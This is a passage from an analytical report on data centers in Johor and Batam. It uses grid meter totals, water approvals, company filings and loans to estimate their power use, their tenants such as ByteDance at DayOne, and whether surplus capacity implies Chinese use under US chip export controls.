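The 11% comes from the energy ministry, which expects national demand of 22.5 GW in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). That is slightly above the record peak of April 2026, so it is presumably a peak too, and 11% of it would be 2.5 GW. If the 11% instead refers to electricity used over the year, data centers' average demand would be closer to 1.7 GW. The ministry expects data centers to account for 21% of national demand of 49.8 GW by 2050. By these figures, they would account for less than a third of the growth in demand, so the article's title exaggerates their role.

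BMI's forecast of 30,000 GWh (30 terawatt-hours) for Johor's data centers in 2031 would be 18% of the peninsula's electricity supply, up from 6% in 2026. The forecast is bold because it implies an average draw of 3.4 GW. If 68% of Tenaga's contracted capacity is in Johor, as RHB reports, the state's data centers have reserved about 5.6 GW. Operators would have to build all of it within five years and run it at 61% of the contracted maximum. At the 23% that completed sites drew in March, they would average only 1.3 GW.

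An Energy Commission official estimates that data centers could account for up to 31% of the peninsula's power demand in 2035. *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026) cites a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie of about 40% for Johor alone. The two figures are compatible because Johor has far more data centers for its size than the rest of the peninsula. All these forecasts depend on how many chips operators can get, and the US license requirement of November 2026 may have made some of the older forecasts too high.

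### Checking images against meters

Metered totals can be used to check estimates based on images and market surveys. Cushman & Wakefield counted 1,110 MW of operating IT capacity in Johor in the first half of 2026. At a peak PUE of 1.25 to 1.4, those sites would need about 1,390 to 1,550 MW at full load. Johor's share of the 1,054 MW drawn in March isn't public, but 68% to 80% seems reasonable. RHB puts Johor's share of Tenaga's data-center capacity at 68%, and AMRO put its share of Malaysia's operating capacity at around 80% in 2024. Johor's data centers would then have drawn about 720 to 840 MW, or 46–61% of their full-load power.

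That is somewhat below Epoch AI's typical 60–80%, as expected where many buildings are new. The consultancy's count is therefore fairly consistent with metered power use. Tenaga's figure for completed projects would give Johor about 3.1 GW, roughly twice the facility power of the sites the consultancy considers operational. Estimates of chip numbers from grid data should start from the power drawn, or at least not from the 4.5 GW.

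The test is weaker for a single campus. Epoch AI estimates that DayOne's Nusajaya campus had 240 MW of IT power from January 2026. With the same range of PUE and average use of 60–80%, the campus would draw about 180 to 270 MW, or 17–26% of all data-center power on the peninsula in March. That share is plausible for a campus with more than a fifth of Johor's operating capacity, but the national total would also be consistent with Nusajaya being half empty and data centers elsewhere being slightly busier.

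Changes in load over time are more informative. Epoch AI dates 190 MW of Nusajaya's capacity to 22 January 2026. If the new buildings had filled immediately, they would have added between 140 and 210 MW to the national load. The load of all the peninsula's data centers rose by 204 MW between December and March, so Nusajaya would have accounted for about 70% or more of the increase, leaving very little for dozens of other sites. More likely, the buildings were still filling in March, or some of their servers had started before January. The meter readings are consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of the campus's capacity, but they cast doubt on treating the opening date as the date when all the chips were working.

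The same calculation can be used to test Epoch AI's October figure. Epoch AI expected four more buildings to add 233 MW of IT power, so they would draw another 175 to 260 MW at typical use. The largest quarterly increase for the whole peninsula up to March was 204 MW. If the national load for the last quarter of 2026 rises by much less than 175 MW, the new buildings can't have been running normally by then. A larger increase would be harder to interpret, since other campuses are also growing.

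A meter reading for Nusajaya itself would be far more useful, because an investigator would no longer need to guess the capacity of the cooling towers. Suppose the campus used 150,000 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month. That is an average of 208 MW over 720 hours, and at an operating PUE of 1.3 the computers would use 160 MW of it. But the investigator still couldn't tell what hardware was running, because 160 MW could power about 110,000 H100s at maximum power, a larger number of partly idle ones, or a mixture of AI chips and ordinary servers.

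### What the pattern of use could reveal

A data center's load shape, the way its power use changes over seconds and hours, gives some information about what its computers are doing. When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips work in step on the same calculation. Their power use stays high for days or weeks but can drop suddenly when they all pause to save their progress or wait for data. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that such pauses could instantly change a data center's power use by tens of megawatts.

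Chips that answer users' questions are less synchronized, because requests arrive at different moments. Their total load tends to rise and fall with users' daily activity, unless the operator runs other work when demand is low. Idle servers still draw some power, so a hall that uses almost none is more likely to be empty or switched off than to hold servers that are on but unused.

An investigator with detailed readings could therefore make a reasonable guess at whether a hall was mostly training models, serving users or standing idle. Guessing who the users were would be much harder. A daily peak in the Malaysian evening might suggest Asian rather than American customers, but Malaysia, Singapore and China share a time zone. The pattern also couldn't easily show whether a Chinese tenant qualified for the US exemption for recommender systems, because people use shopping apps and chatbots at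 similar hours.

Hourly figures would be enough to show a daily rhythm, but they would average away the sudden drops typical of training. Those drops might not appear at the grid meter at all if the data center has batteries that smooth its load. The operator can measure individual racks or halls, so it can tell what they are doing much better than Tenaga can.

Public electricity totals contain almost no information about how a data center's power use varies over time. A hall that runs at 50 MW all month uses the same amount of electricity as one that runs at 100 MW for half the month. Tenaga's published figure also combines dozens of data centers, so a drop in one campus's use can offset a rise in another's. Even Aurora's model of the Malaysian power market doesn't distinguish between types of data center or their load profiles.

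### Power that does not come from the grid

Grid records will miss some of the electricity if operators build their own power plants. Telecompaper's *DayOne and TNB explore 1.5 GW on-site power supply* reports that DayOne and Tenaga's generation subsidiary agreed in August 2026 to study up to 1.5 GW of on-site generation for a planned campus in Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur. That is more than all the peninsula's data centers drew in March. The Star's *Citaglobal, TNB Genco team up for TIZA AI data centre park* (2026) reports a similar plan for up to 1.3 GW at an AI data-center park in Pahang, on the east coast, with no grid connection.

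Both plans are only memorandums of understanding, and neither site is in Johor. If companies build them, Tenaga's grid totals could omit the sites' consumption, and would understate the power use of a campus that ran on its own supply alongside the grid. Such a site would still be difficult to hide, because a gas plant of that size needs a pipeline, tall stacks and its own cooling, all easy to see from above, and Tenaga's subsidiary would know how much power it produced.

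Malaysia also plans a separate wholesale electricity market for large users such as data centers. The market could improve the public record if its operator publishes how much these users buy, or worsen it if their purchases move out of Tenaga's quarterly totals into private contracts.

### Batam

Batam has its own grid and its own utility, PLN Batam, so none of the Malaysian figures cover it. The public record consists mostly of individual contracts and occasional system-wide totals reported by local newspapers and officials. No one seems to publish regular figures for the power that data centers draw. An analyst can learn that DayOne has contracted for about 450 MW at Kabil, but not how much has been connected or used.

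The small size of Batam's grid partly makes up for this. As of July 2026, the record peak on the combined Batam and Bintan system was 756.5 MW. DayOne's full contract would equal 59% of that peak, but only 2% of the record peak on the Malaysian peninsula. A large data center starting up on Batam would be hard to miss even in the grid's total demand.

The total could also help settle the disagreement about how busy the existing sites are. Batam's two running data centers have about 77 MW of capacity. If this is IT power and they were as busy as a typical large AI site, they would draw about 60 to 85 MW, around a tenth of the system's peak. If they were still using only the 6 MW that JLL reported in August 2025, their share would be closer to 1%. Monthly consumption figures from before and after Oracle's halls opened could probably show which is right, if PLN Batam also disclosed how much electricity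 use by factories, hotels and homes had grown.

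## What permits, company filings and loans reveal about owners and tenants

Data-center tenants rarely have to identify themselves to the public, but they do have to identify themselves to the operator. The operator, in turn, has to give planners, banks and stock exchanges a good deal of information, and some of it becomes public. In Johor, one of the most revealing documents about tenants is a prospectus that DayOne wrote for American investors more than three years after builders began clearing land for its Nusajaya campus.

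### What each document contains

| Document | When it usually appears | What it can show | Whom it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment incentive | Before construction | Promised spending, sometimes MW | The applicant, often a local subsidiary |
| Planning approval | Before construction | Site boundary, floor area, height | The landowner or developer |
| Environmental or water permit | Before construction or opening | Type of cooling, water volume | The developer or operator |
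| Contractor's stock exchange notice | When the builder wins the contract | Price, completion date | The client, unless it asks for secrecy |
| Loan announcement | During construction or a later refinancing | Amount, country | The borrower and some of the banks |
| Generator license | Before the backup generators run | Number and size of generators | The operator |
| Annual report or share prospectus | Often years after the first building opens | Capacity, revenue, dependence on large customers | The operator and its main shareholders |

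Contractors' notices are useful because a listed builder has to announce contracts that could affect its share price, even if its client would rather keep them private. In 2024 the Malaysian builder Gamuda announced a data-center contract near Kuala Lumpur from Pearl Computing Malaysia. Readers had to look up who owned Pearl to learn that it is a Google subsidiary. Other notices describe the client only as a multinational technology company.

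### American permits and Malaysian announcements

In the United States, large diesel generators generally need an air-pollution permit, and many states put the applications online. An application typically lists every generator and its rated power, so an analyst can use it to estimate the site's size. For example, if an application lists 60 generators of 2.5 MW each and ten are spares, the other 50 can supply 125 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.25, that is enough for about 100 MW of IT power.

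Epoch AI used a permit document to check its cooling estimate for Google's Omaha campus. It bases its Nusajaya timeline on satellite and drone images, company disclosures, its cooling model and assumptions about chips, and lists no permits. Malaysian operators also need official approvals, but Malaysia seems to have no comparable public collection of data-center permits. Outsiders learn about approvals in Johor mostly from politicians' statements, which usually give statewide totals.

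### How Johor approves data centers

Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, said in Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026) that every application in the state must pass a technical evaluation before the developer can get planning permission. Developers initially applied for 73 million liters of treated water a day, and the state approved 21 million.

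Developers got 29% of the water they asked for, but the state may have approved a larger share of their projects. A developer could have won permission by switching to air-cooled chillers or recycled wastewater, and one large refused project could account for much of the water that wasn't granted. Onn Hafiz's figures don't show how many projects the state turned down. The federal trade ministry counted 16 hyperscale applications under review in spring 2026, but that count covers the whole country and doesn't include outcomes.

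The reasons for refusals are clearer than the number of projects refused. A state committee rejected liquid-cooled projects because of the water shortage. Developers must now also secure their own power and water supplies.

Water has also become a political issue. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) reported in July on protests over a data-center complex at Johor's southern tip, the first of their kind in Malaysia. In November a state official told Johor's assembly that the state's 19 data centers together used 1.05% of its treated water, according to The Star's *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output* (2026). But a federal minister told parliament in October that officials sometimes approve such projects without considering how much water is available, according to Alhadjri's *Johari warns states against overcommitting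 water for data centres* (2026). The minister was warning the states in general, so Johor's evaluations may be stricter than the practice he described.

Water approvals provide a rough check on cooling capacity. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a cooling tower that removes 1 MW all day evaporates about 36,000 liters. Flushing out water to prevent mineral buildup brings the total to perhaps 45,000 liters. At that rate, 21 million liters a day could remove about 470 MW of heat. Johor's data centers probably drew between 720 and 840 MW in March 2026, nearly all of which became heat. If the 21 million liters covers all the approvals in force, cooling towers using treated water can't be removing all that heat. The remaining sites probably use air-cooled chillers or other water sources.

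### Batam's zones

Investors in Batam's free-trade zone can import equipment without paying the usual duties, and BP Batam allocates the land. Nongsa is also a special economic zone, which can bring further tax breaks and simpler licensing. DayOne's planned campus at Kabil is outside Nongsa Digital Park, according to Converge Digest's *Singapore's DayOne Accelerates Growth with US$4.5 Billion Raise*. Companies apply for business licenses through Indonesia's national online system, and large projects also need environmental approval.

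BP Batam tends to publicize the investors it attracts, so the public record is better on developers than on their customers. For example, it announced Firmus's 360 MW project with DayOne and Nvidia. Meta is expected to be the main tenant, according to press reports cited in 金融界's *字节御用数据中心，要IPO了* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site about DayOne's planned share listing. Firmus plans to install at least 170,000 advanced chips there, according to the same article.

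### How DayOne separated from GDS

DayOne began as the overseas business of GDS, a Shanghai-based company that runs data centers in China. According to 金融界, ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, first appeared among GDS's customers in 2020. DayOne bought land in Johor and at Nongsa in 2021, according to its *About us* page. Someone who knew GDS's customer list could therefore have guessed that ByteDance would be a tenant before the data centers were built, though GDS had other large Chinese customers, including Tencent and Alibaba.

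In 2022, GDS set up a separate company for the overseas sites, registered in the Cayman Islands and based in Singapore. GDS's stake shrank over the next few years as new investors bought shares. It was about 52.7% after the first funding round, according to *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, and 35.6% at the end of 2024. The company took the name DayOne on 1 January 2025. GDS now owns 19.4%, slightly less than each of the two largest shareholders, the investment firms Coatue and Hillhouse.

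The first change in control probably had legal consequences. While GDS held a majority, DayOne's predecessor had a Chinese parent, so from November 2023 anyone selling it advanced chips would have needed a US license. A 19.4% stake would not normally make GDS the parent today. But DayOne's customers install their own servers, so for most of its halls the customer's ownership matters more than DayOne's.

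The split also probably left the public with less detailed financial information until DayOne prepared to sell shares, because GDS stopped including the business in its consolidated accounts at the end of 2024. US rules let a company submit a draft prospectus privately before publishing it, and DayOne did so in August 2026, according to w.media's *DayOne files confidentially for US IPO* (2026). DayOne (2026) announced its public filing on 5 October.

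### Reading DayOne's capacity figures

DayOne and press accounts of its filing have given several figures for its capacity, and they measure different things:

| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2024 | 120 MW | In operation in Johor |
| January 2026 | 390 MW | In service in Johor |
| End of June 2026 | 666 MW | Capacity for which customers pay, all countries |
| September 2026 | 962 MW | In service, all countries |
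| September 2026 | about 2,300 MW | Booked by customers, all countries |
| September 2026 | about 4,600 MW | Total, including future capacity |

The 666 MW figure comes from *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026), another Chinese report on the prospectus. On 14 October, DayOne (2026) announced that the capacity it bills for had passed 1 GW. If it used the same definition for both figures, this capacity grew by more than 330 MW in three and a half months. This growth gives some support to Epoch AI's forecast that four more buildings at Nusajaya, totalling 233 MW, would be operating by October.

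Billing is weaker evidence that the servers were running. DayOne's contracts usually last 10 to 15 years and are take-or-pay, so a customer can owe rent on an empty hall. Electricity charges would be a better guide, because DayOne generally passes on the cost of the power customers use. If it reported these charges separately for Malaysia, an analyst could divide them by the electricity price to estimate consumption. For example, $50 million over half a year at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour would mean an average draw of about 95 MW.

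Loans give a rougher estimate. 智东西 reports that DayOne borrowed 15 billion ringgit in June 2025 and another 15 billion in October 2026. Together they total a little over $7.3 billion at the article's exchange rates, so the $7.2 billion of Malaysian financing in DayOne's October announcement is most likely the combined amount. Epoch AI's costs for Nusajaya, excluding servers and networking, come to about $12.5 million per megawatt of IT power. At that price, $7.2 billion would build about 580 MW. The true figure could be higher, because shareholders' money pays for part of the construction, or lower if some of the loan replaces older debt. We can infer little about chips from DayOne's borrowing, because its customers have to pay for them.

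### How an anonymous customer became ByteDance

Accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. DayOne disclosed two such customers and described the larger one as a technology company with a leading global short-video platform. That customer provided 69.4% of DayOne's revenue in 2025 and 69.2% in the first half of 2026.

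That description leaves few candidates, and DayOne's Finnish sites narrow them further. 金融界 points out that DayOne has developed campuses in Kouvola and Lahti, and that "the customer" has booked all 281 MW. TikTok had announced data centers in the same two places. The Information, an American technology news site, then reported from unnamed sources that the customer was ByteDance. It also reported that ByteDance had committed to rent 838 MW in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland for video services and online shopping. If that total includes the Finnish 281 MW, Malaysia and Thailand account for 557 MW.

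Without relying on anonymous sources, one can also calculate from the prospectus that the largest customer provided between about 65% and 80% of DayOne's Malaysian revenue in the first half of 2026. Malaysia provided 87.0% of DayOne's total revenue in that period, and all other countries 13.0%. The lower figure assumes that the customer paid all of the revenue from other countries, so that only 56.2% of total revenue came from its payments in Malaysia. The upper figure assumes that it paid none of the revenue from other countries.

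The second customer, reportedly Oracle, provided 15.1% of DayOne's revenue, more than DayOne earned in all countries outside Malaysia combined. Oracle therefore probably rents from DayOne in Malaysia as well as on Batam, unless DayOne assigns revenue to countries by something other than data-center location.

ByteDance was almost certainly DayOne's main tenant in Malaysia in early 2026. This doesn't show that it used any particular hall at Nusajaya, because DayOne also has a campus at Kempas and the published breakdowns don't assign customers to campuses. It also doesn't show what equipment was in the halls, because ByteDance needs many ordinary servers for its short-video business, and the US exemption for recommender systems could cover some of its AI chips. Epoch AI still lists the owner of Nusajaya's chips as unknown, which seems right.

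ByteDance's share of DayOne's business will probably fall. The Information reported that ByteDance accounted for less than half of DayOne's contracts for 2027. The public may not be able to follow the change, because DayOne was considering a smaller or later share sale in October. If DayOne doesn't list, it may never publish a regular annual report. ByteDance is also private. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, face a similar problem inside China, where the biggest data-center tenant files no annual report with US regulators and several of the largest landlords have never listed.

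### Tenants too small for a prospectus

A tenant can matter a lot for US export controls and still be well below the 10% threshold in the accounts. The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026) reports that a company called Speedmatrix rented 18 MW from DayOne in Malaysia. That is less than 2% of the capacity DayOne had in service in September, but it could power H100s with about 16 times the computing allowed by the US threshold for unlicensed remote access.

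Speedmatrix is a unit of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under US investigation. After the United States put both on its Entity List in November 2026, DayOne began telling its lenders that it would end the contracts within 90 days. These discussions are public only because people familiar with them spoke to journalists.

Banks have good reason to want to know who the tenants are, since the rent repays the loan and a tenant that can't get chips may stop paying. A lender's files may therefore identify tenants better than planning records do, but they are private. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that lenders and investors have been reassessing the risks in Johor since the new US rule. They will probably look more closely at who the final user is, and some of what they learn may leak.

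### Chinese operators and Chinese tenants

DayOne's history gives some support to the inference that an operator with Chinese origins has Chinese tenants, because GDS was serving ByteDance before DayOne existed and the relationship continued abroad. Cole (2026), in *DayOne Closes $4.5B Series C as GDS’ Overseas Unit Eyes $20B IPO*, still called the company GDS's overseas unit in June, when GDS already owned only a minority stake. Asia Tech Review's *DayOne* treats the company as a template for other Chinese businesses under political pressure, which could separate their foreign assets, dilute the parent's stake and adopt a new name.

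The inference still fails for individual buildings. At Nongsa, Oracle is the tenant of DayOne's only operating site on Batam, and Meta may be the main user of the Firmus campus. Labeling every DayOne hall as Chinese computing would therefore misidentify the Oracle site.

Chinese companies also use data centers whose operators have no Chinese origins. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian company YTL. In Norway, ByteDance rented from the British company Nscale. An investigator who looked only at Chinese-founded operators would have missed both cases.

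An operator's origin is therefore a reasonable clue about where to start looking, but fairly weak evidence about any one hall. Nobody seems to have published tenant lists for enough operators to measure how strong the clue is.

### Secrecy clauses, holding companies and unbuilt projects

Data-center contracts commonly forbid the operator to name its customer, but some companies disclose their own plans. Oracle had a commercial reason to announce a cloud region on Batam, and Firmus wanted investors to know about its plans. A Chinese company worried about US restrictions has a strong reason to stay anonymous. A count of publicly named tenants will therefore probably understate the Chinese share of tenants in the hubs. The bias may grow, because the Malaysian authorities have advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven blacklisted companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises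 data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

Holding companies add a step to tracing owners and tenants. Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, reports that Nscale didn't name ByteDance in its share-sale filing. Morales explains that a supporting document listed a significant customer called Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a ByteDance subsidiary. This link was easy to find, because anyone can buy a Singapore company's ownership records from the official registry. If the shareholder is a Cayman Islands company, ownership often can't be traced further, because the islands don't publish shareholder registers.

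Announced projects cause the opposite problem: they add capacity to the record that may never exist. When Firmus canceled its share sale in October 2026, it had plans for 1,600 MW but was operating only 46 MW in total. The Batam project may still go ahead, but it now needs financing in a worse market. The same 360 MW could also appear in Firmus's plans, DayOne's bookings and BP Batam's total, so adding the three could count it three times.

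Investment totals are even harder to convert to megawatts. Mustaffa reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. At Epoch AI's costs for Nusajaya, that would pay for about 800 MW of data centers with servers, or about 2,400 MW without them. Some of the money may be for other cloud services, and companies don't always spend what they promise.

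## Does capacity beyond local demand point to Chinese users?

Johor has about 4 million people and more than 1,100 MW of operating data centers, far more than its residents could keep busy. It is tempting to infer that Chinese companies use the rest, since they have trouble buying Nvidia's best chips at home. The inference rests on four premises:

1. Outsiders know how much capacity Johor has.
2. They can estimate how much of it local users need.
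3. The difference is real, and larger than the errors in both figures.
4. Chinese users explain the difference better than anyone else does.

The difference is surplus capacity. A fair estimate also has to subtract other customers who could plausibly be there, and space that nobody uses:

surplus = usable capacity − domestic demand − demand from Singapore and the region − capacity for US and other foreign cloud companies − empty or speculative space

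Every term has to be in the same unit, here megawatts of IT capacity. Statistics on electricity use usually give the average power that whole facilities draw. At a PUE of 1.35 and 70% of full load, a site with 100 MW of IT capacity draws about 95 MW on average. The two corrections nearly cancel, so 1 MW of average consumption can be treated as about 1 MW of IT capacity.

### Usable capacity

Cushman & Wakefield counted 1,110 MW operating in Johor in the first half of 2026, and JLL counted 850 MW. Caixin's *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽* (2026) reports a far higher count from datacenterHawk, a research firm owned by S&P, which found 2,632 MW in operation, with 1,654 MW in multi-tenant data centers and 978 MW in hyperscale ones.

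A few months of growth can't explain that gap. datacenterHawk may be counting the power available to each campus, including halls that aren't finished. Tenaga's completed connections in Johor total roughly 3.1 GW, enough for 2.2 to 2.5 GW of IT power. Johor's data centers probably drew only 720 to 840 MW in March, so most of the additional capacity can't have been in use then.

The estimated surplus depends heavily on the capacity count. Whatever the estimate of local demand, starting from 2,632 MW gives a surplus about 1,500 MW larger than starting from 1,110 MW. Using planned capacity would inflate the surplus even more. Mustaffa quotes Malaysia's trade minister as saying in November that the country's 117 data centers had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW. Subtracting Malaysian demand from that figure would leave a surplus of over 20 GW, nearly all of it unbuilt or unused. A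 range of 850 to 1,110 MW seems right for capacity that customers could use in mid-2026.

### Malaysian demand

There is no direct measurement of how much data-center capacity Malaysians use, so it has to be estimated from global consumption. The International Energy Agency put the world's data-center consumption at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 GW, or 5.8 watts per person. At that rate, Malaysia's 34 million people would need about 200 MW. Scaling instead by Malaysia's share of world GDP, about 0.4%, gives 180 MW.

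Estimates of Malaysian demand based on US data-center use differ widely depending on whether they are scaled by population or GDP. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of about 60 watts per American. The same rate would imply 2,000 MW for Malaysia if scaled by population and 300 MW if scaled by GDP. The population-based figure is surely too high, because Malaysians are much poorer than Americans and American data centers also serve the rest of the world.

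Cloud spending is closer to what we want to measure, but it is harder to estimate. Gartner, a research firm, forecast about $720 billion of public-cloud spending worldwide in 2025. If all the world's data-center power served that spending, each billion dollars would correspond to about 65 MW. If we assume Malaysian customers spend $3 billion a year, they would need about 200 MW. The ratio overstates the power used per dollar because many companies still run their own servers.

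Estimates based on AI use vary the most. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2025 that an average ChatGPT question took 0.34 watt-hours. If 20 million Malaysians each asked 20 questions a day, the chips answering them would draw less than 6 MW on average. If those people used AI agents instead and needed 100 times as much energy, the chips would draw 570 MW. Neither figure includes training, which Malaysian companies do little of.

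The data centers Malaysia built before and outside the Johor boom give a more local clue to domestic demand. AMRO lists 504.9 MW of existing data centers in 2024, of which 396.9 MW was in Johor. The other 108 MW, nearly all around Kuala Lumpur, had been built since the 1990s and probably served mostly domestic customers. This capacity likely underestimates national demand, because many Malaysian companies and their users relied on servers in Singapore.

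| Method | Malaysian demand |
|---|---|
| AI questions only (20 million people, 20 a day) | 6 MW |
| Data centers outside Johor in 2024 | 108 MW |
| GDP, at the world ratio | 180 MW |
| Population, at the world ratio | 200 MW |
| Cloud spending of $3 billion | 200 MW |
| GDP, at the US ratio | 300 MW |
| AI agents only (100 times the energy) | 570 MW |
| Population, at the US ratio | 2,000 MW |

Several methods give estimates between 100 and 300 MW, but they agree partly because three of them scale down the same world total. The world and US totals are from 2023 and 2024, and demand has grown quickly since, so about 150 to 500 MW for the whole country seems reasonable. The data centers around Kuala Lumpur could serve about 100 MW of this, which leaves 50 to 400 MW for Johor.

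### Demand from Singapore and the region

The size of the surplus also depends on how "local" is defined. At the world average of 5.8 watts per person, Johor's residents would need 23 MW, Malaysia 200 MW, and Southeast Asia's roughly 690 million people about 4,000 MW. If local demand means only Johor's, 98% of the state's capacity is surplus, but Johor and Singapore together have too little capacity to meet the whole region's demand.

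Regional companies do use Johor's data centers. DC Byte's *Market Spotlight SIJORI* (2025), which covers Singapore, Johor and nearby Indonesian islands, lists Singapore's SEA Group, owner of the shopping site Shopee, as the anchor tenant of a major data center in Johor. The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* reports that Yeoh Keong Hann, an executive at the Malaysian operator YTL, expected many clients that wanted to "lump South-East Asian demand together" at its Johor campus.

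The overflow from Singapore is harder to estimate, partly because trackers disagree on how much capacity Singapore has. EdgeProp reports Knight Frank's figure of 1,118 MW, while Huxiu's *再过半年，东南亚最大的机房群就不在新加坡了* (2026) cites about 1.46 GW from BMI and nearly 2 GW from Goldman Sachs. If the true figure is 1,118 MW, and Singapore would have grown by another 5–10% a year over the past five years without rationing, it would now have 310 to 680 MW more. From a base of 2 GW, the missing capacity would be 550 to 1,220 MW, which could account for every operating data center in Johor.

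But much of the capacity Singapore turned away would have served American and Chinese companies, not Singaporeans. Singapore probably already has more capacity than its users need. Allowing for this, about 100 to 500 MW of Johor's capacity could serve Singaporean and other regional demand.

### American and other foreign cloud companies

Nobody publishes the American share of Johor's capacity, but a forecast about American companies leaving Malaysia gives an indirect estimate. President Trump announced in November that he would restrict US companies from building data centers overseas. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) reports that the research house Kenanga thinks about 36% of the largest US cloud companies' overseas capacity could move home, which would affect about 10% of Malaysia's pipeline. Dividing 10% by 36% implies that these companies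 hold about 28% of the pipeline. The same share of Johor's operating capacity would be about 310 MW.

Microsoft and Google may have a lower share of the halls already running. Lee (2026), in *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows*, expects the two companies to drive the next wave of AI computing in Malaysia, which suggests that much of their capacity is still to come.

Ownership statistics suggest a similar range, about 180 to 410 MW, for American and other foreign cloud companies. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, finds that companies built only 16% of Southeast Asia's data centers for their own use, compared with 48% in the United States. In Johor, 16% would be about 180 MW, but that leaves out the space American companies rent, such as Oracle's. datacenterHawk's hyperscale category is 37% of its Johor total, which would be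 about 410 MW, though it may include sites that Chinese companies built.

### Empty and speculative space

Johor's official vacancy rate of 0.7% would leave only about 8 MW empty. EdgeProp reports vacancy rates of 20.5% in Jakarta and 23.3% in Bangkok, so Johor looks unusually full.

Electricity use suggests more unused capacity than leases do. Johor's data centers drew an estimated 46–61% of their full-load power in March. If fully occupied halls would have drawn 70%, then 13% to 34% of the capacity, or about 140 to 380 MW, had no working servers. Tenants had leased those halls but not yet filled them. Johor's empty capacity could therefore be as low as 10 MW if we count unleased space, or as high as 380 MW if we count space without working servers.

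Speculative building matters much more when the analysis starts from planned capacity. *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026) reports that planned capacity in Southeast Asia is four times operating capacity. Nikkei Asia found that many operators in the region were probably building ahead of demand, and that the developers UEM Sunrise and Logos had scrapped a 350 MW project in Johor a year after announcing it.

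Operators may also reserve electricity they are not sure they will use. A former manager of a Malaysian data-center project told Mustaffa that operators did this to lock in the price, because the possible profit could exceed the penalty for not using the power. He said they had earmarked half of that capacity for Chinese clients, and that up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never materialize. He is a single unnamed source, but his account fits Tenaga's figures, which show far more reserved power than consumption. It also means some of the "surplus" power may be for Chinese customers who have not arrived and now may never arrive.

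### The sum for Johor

| Term | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Usable IT capacity | 850 MW | 1,110 MW |
| Malaysian demand served from Johor | 50 MW | 400 MW |
| Demand from Singapore and the region | 100 MW | 500 MW |
| US and other foreign cloud companies | 180 MW | 410 MW |
| Empty space | 10 MW | 380 MW |

If capacity is at the top of its range and demand is at the bottom, the surplus is 1,110 − 50 − 100 − 180 − 10 = 770 MW. With the lowest capacity and highest demand, it is 850 − 400 − 500 − 410 − 380 = −840 MW, a shortfall. The midpoints of the ranges give −35 MW, or about zero.

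The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they were independent and every value within each range were equally likely, the surplus would fall between about −400 and +300 MW nine times in ten. That interval is still too wide to show whether there is a surplus. The third premise therefore fails for Johor, at least with public data. Capacity almost certainly exceeds *Malaysian* demand, but the surplus shrinks or disappears after subtracting demand from other foreign customers.

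A negative surplus would mean that customers use more capacity than Johor has, which is impossible, so some of the demand must be served elsewhere or counted twice. Double counting is hard to avoid because the terms mix up where users are with which company serves them. When ByteDance runs TikTok for Indonesian users on servers in Johor, it is both a Chinese tenant and a source of regional demand, so subtracting regional demand removes its servers from the surplus that is supposed to reveal Chinese companies.

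This could hide a lot of capacity. Knight Frank counted 260 MW of new leases in Johor in the first half of 2025, and social media platforms took 61% of it, or 159 MW, according to Malay Mail (2025). w.media's *Johor data centers 99% taken up* attributes the other 39% to AI demand. Whether the 159 MW counts as regional demand or Chinese use depends on which platforms leased it and what the analyst is trying to find out.

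Subtracting American companies' capacity has the same problem. BeBeez reports that DayOne partnered with Oracle to serve ByteDance. If so, some capacity that looks American in a lease or import record has a Chinese user, and subtracting all of Oracle's space would remove that capacity from the surplus.

### Ireland and Virginia

Other places have far more data centers than their residents need and are not suspected of evading export controls. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft use data centers in Ireland to serve customers across Europe. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that data centers used nearly 7,000 GWh in 2024, about 22% of the country's metered electricity. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, near Washington. The Electric Power Research Institute estimated that data centers in the state used about 34,000 GWh in 2023, roughly a quarter of its electricity.

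| Place | Average power drawn | Population | MW per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2023) | 20,100 MW | 335 million | 60 |
| Ireland (2024) | 790 MW | 5.4 million | about 150 |
| Johor (March 2026) | 720–840 MW | 4.0 million | 180–210 |
| Virginia (2023) | 3,860 MW | 8.7 million | about 440 |

Johor's data centers draw somewhat more power per person than Ireland's and less than half as much as Virginia's. Johor's true figure is slightly lower than the one given here, which uses its population from the 2020 census. Most of Virginia's data centers are in a few northern counties with under 3 million people, and those counties alone probably draw around 1,000 MW per million people. Fortune (2025) suggested that Johor could overtake Northern Virginia if it kept growing at the same pace, but Virginia's data centers drew about five times as much power in 2023 as Johor's did in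 early 2026.

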